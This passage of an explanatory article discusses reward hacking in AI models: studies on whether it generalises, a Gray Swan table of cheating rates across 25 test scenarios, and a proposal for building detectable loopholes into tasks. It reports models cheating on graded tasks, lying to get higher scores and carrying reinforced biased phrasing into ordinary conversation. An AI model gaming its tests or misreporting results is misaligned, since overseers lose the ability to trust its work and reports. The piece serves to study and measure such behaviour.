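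The two Anthropic studies started from different models and used different training, so the narrower spread in the second doesn't refute the first. The restriction to graded tasks also isn't a reliable safeguard, because a user could try to supply the cue as Anthropic did, with a few words and a visible grader.

It is also doubtful that the restriction would apply to biased text. The pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist separates long, planned exploits from what he calls reflexes, such as a habit of writing like clickbait. In Astral Codex Ten's account of his theory, planned exploits stay confined to the kind of task that rewards them, while reflexes carry over into ordinary use. Nostalgebraist bases this mainly on his own daily use of two recent models. If he is right, a biased phrase reinforced by feedback would turn up in ordinary conversations, like the clickbait style.

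### Comparing the models on the market

Companies rarely publish how often their models cheat, so an outside comparison is useful. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched one on 1 December 2026, according to IT之家's *AI 作弊率测试出炉*. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives these rates over 25 test scenarios:

| Model | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
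| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places in Gray Swan's ranking, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*, relaying a TechCrunch report. Gray Swan says it pays for the public tests and decides on the conclusions itself, although it developed 12 other safety tests with Nvidia, whose models it also ranks.

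The difference between the top two companies may not mean much. If all 25 scenarios count equally, a model that always cheats in one and never in the others gets 4%. The gap between the top and the bottom means more, since Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 16 scenarios to reach 62.8%. But the rates depend on which opportunities to cheat the testers included and recognised. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, argue that there is still no reliable way to measure reward hacking at scale. They propose building detectable loopholes into the tasks, so that researchers don't have to search through records of a model's behaviour afterwards.

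These figures measure cheating on tasks, so a model with a rate of 0.8% could still write biased or hateful text. Gray Swan tests for ideological bias separately. We also can't tell from the rates which training method worked, because the companies' models differ in pretraining data, training tasks and rewards as well as in any remedies for hacking.
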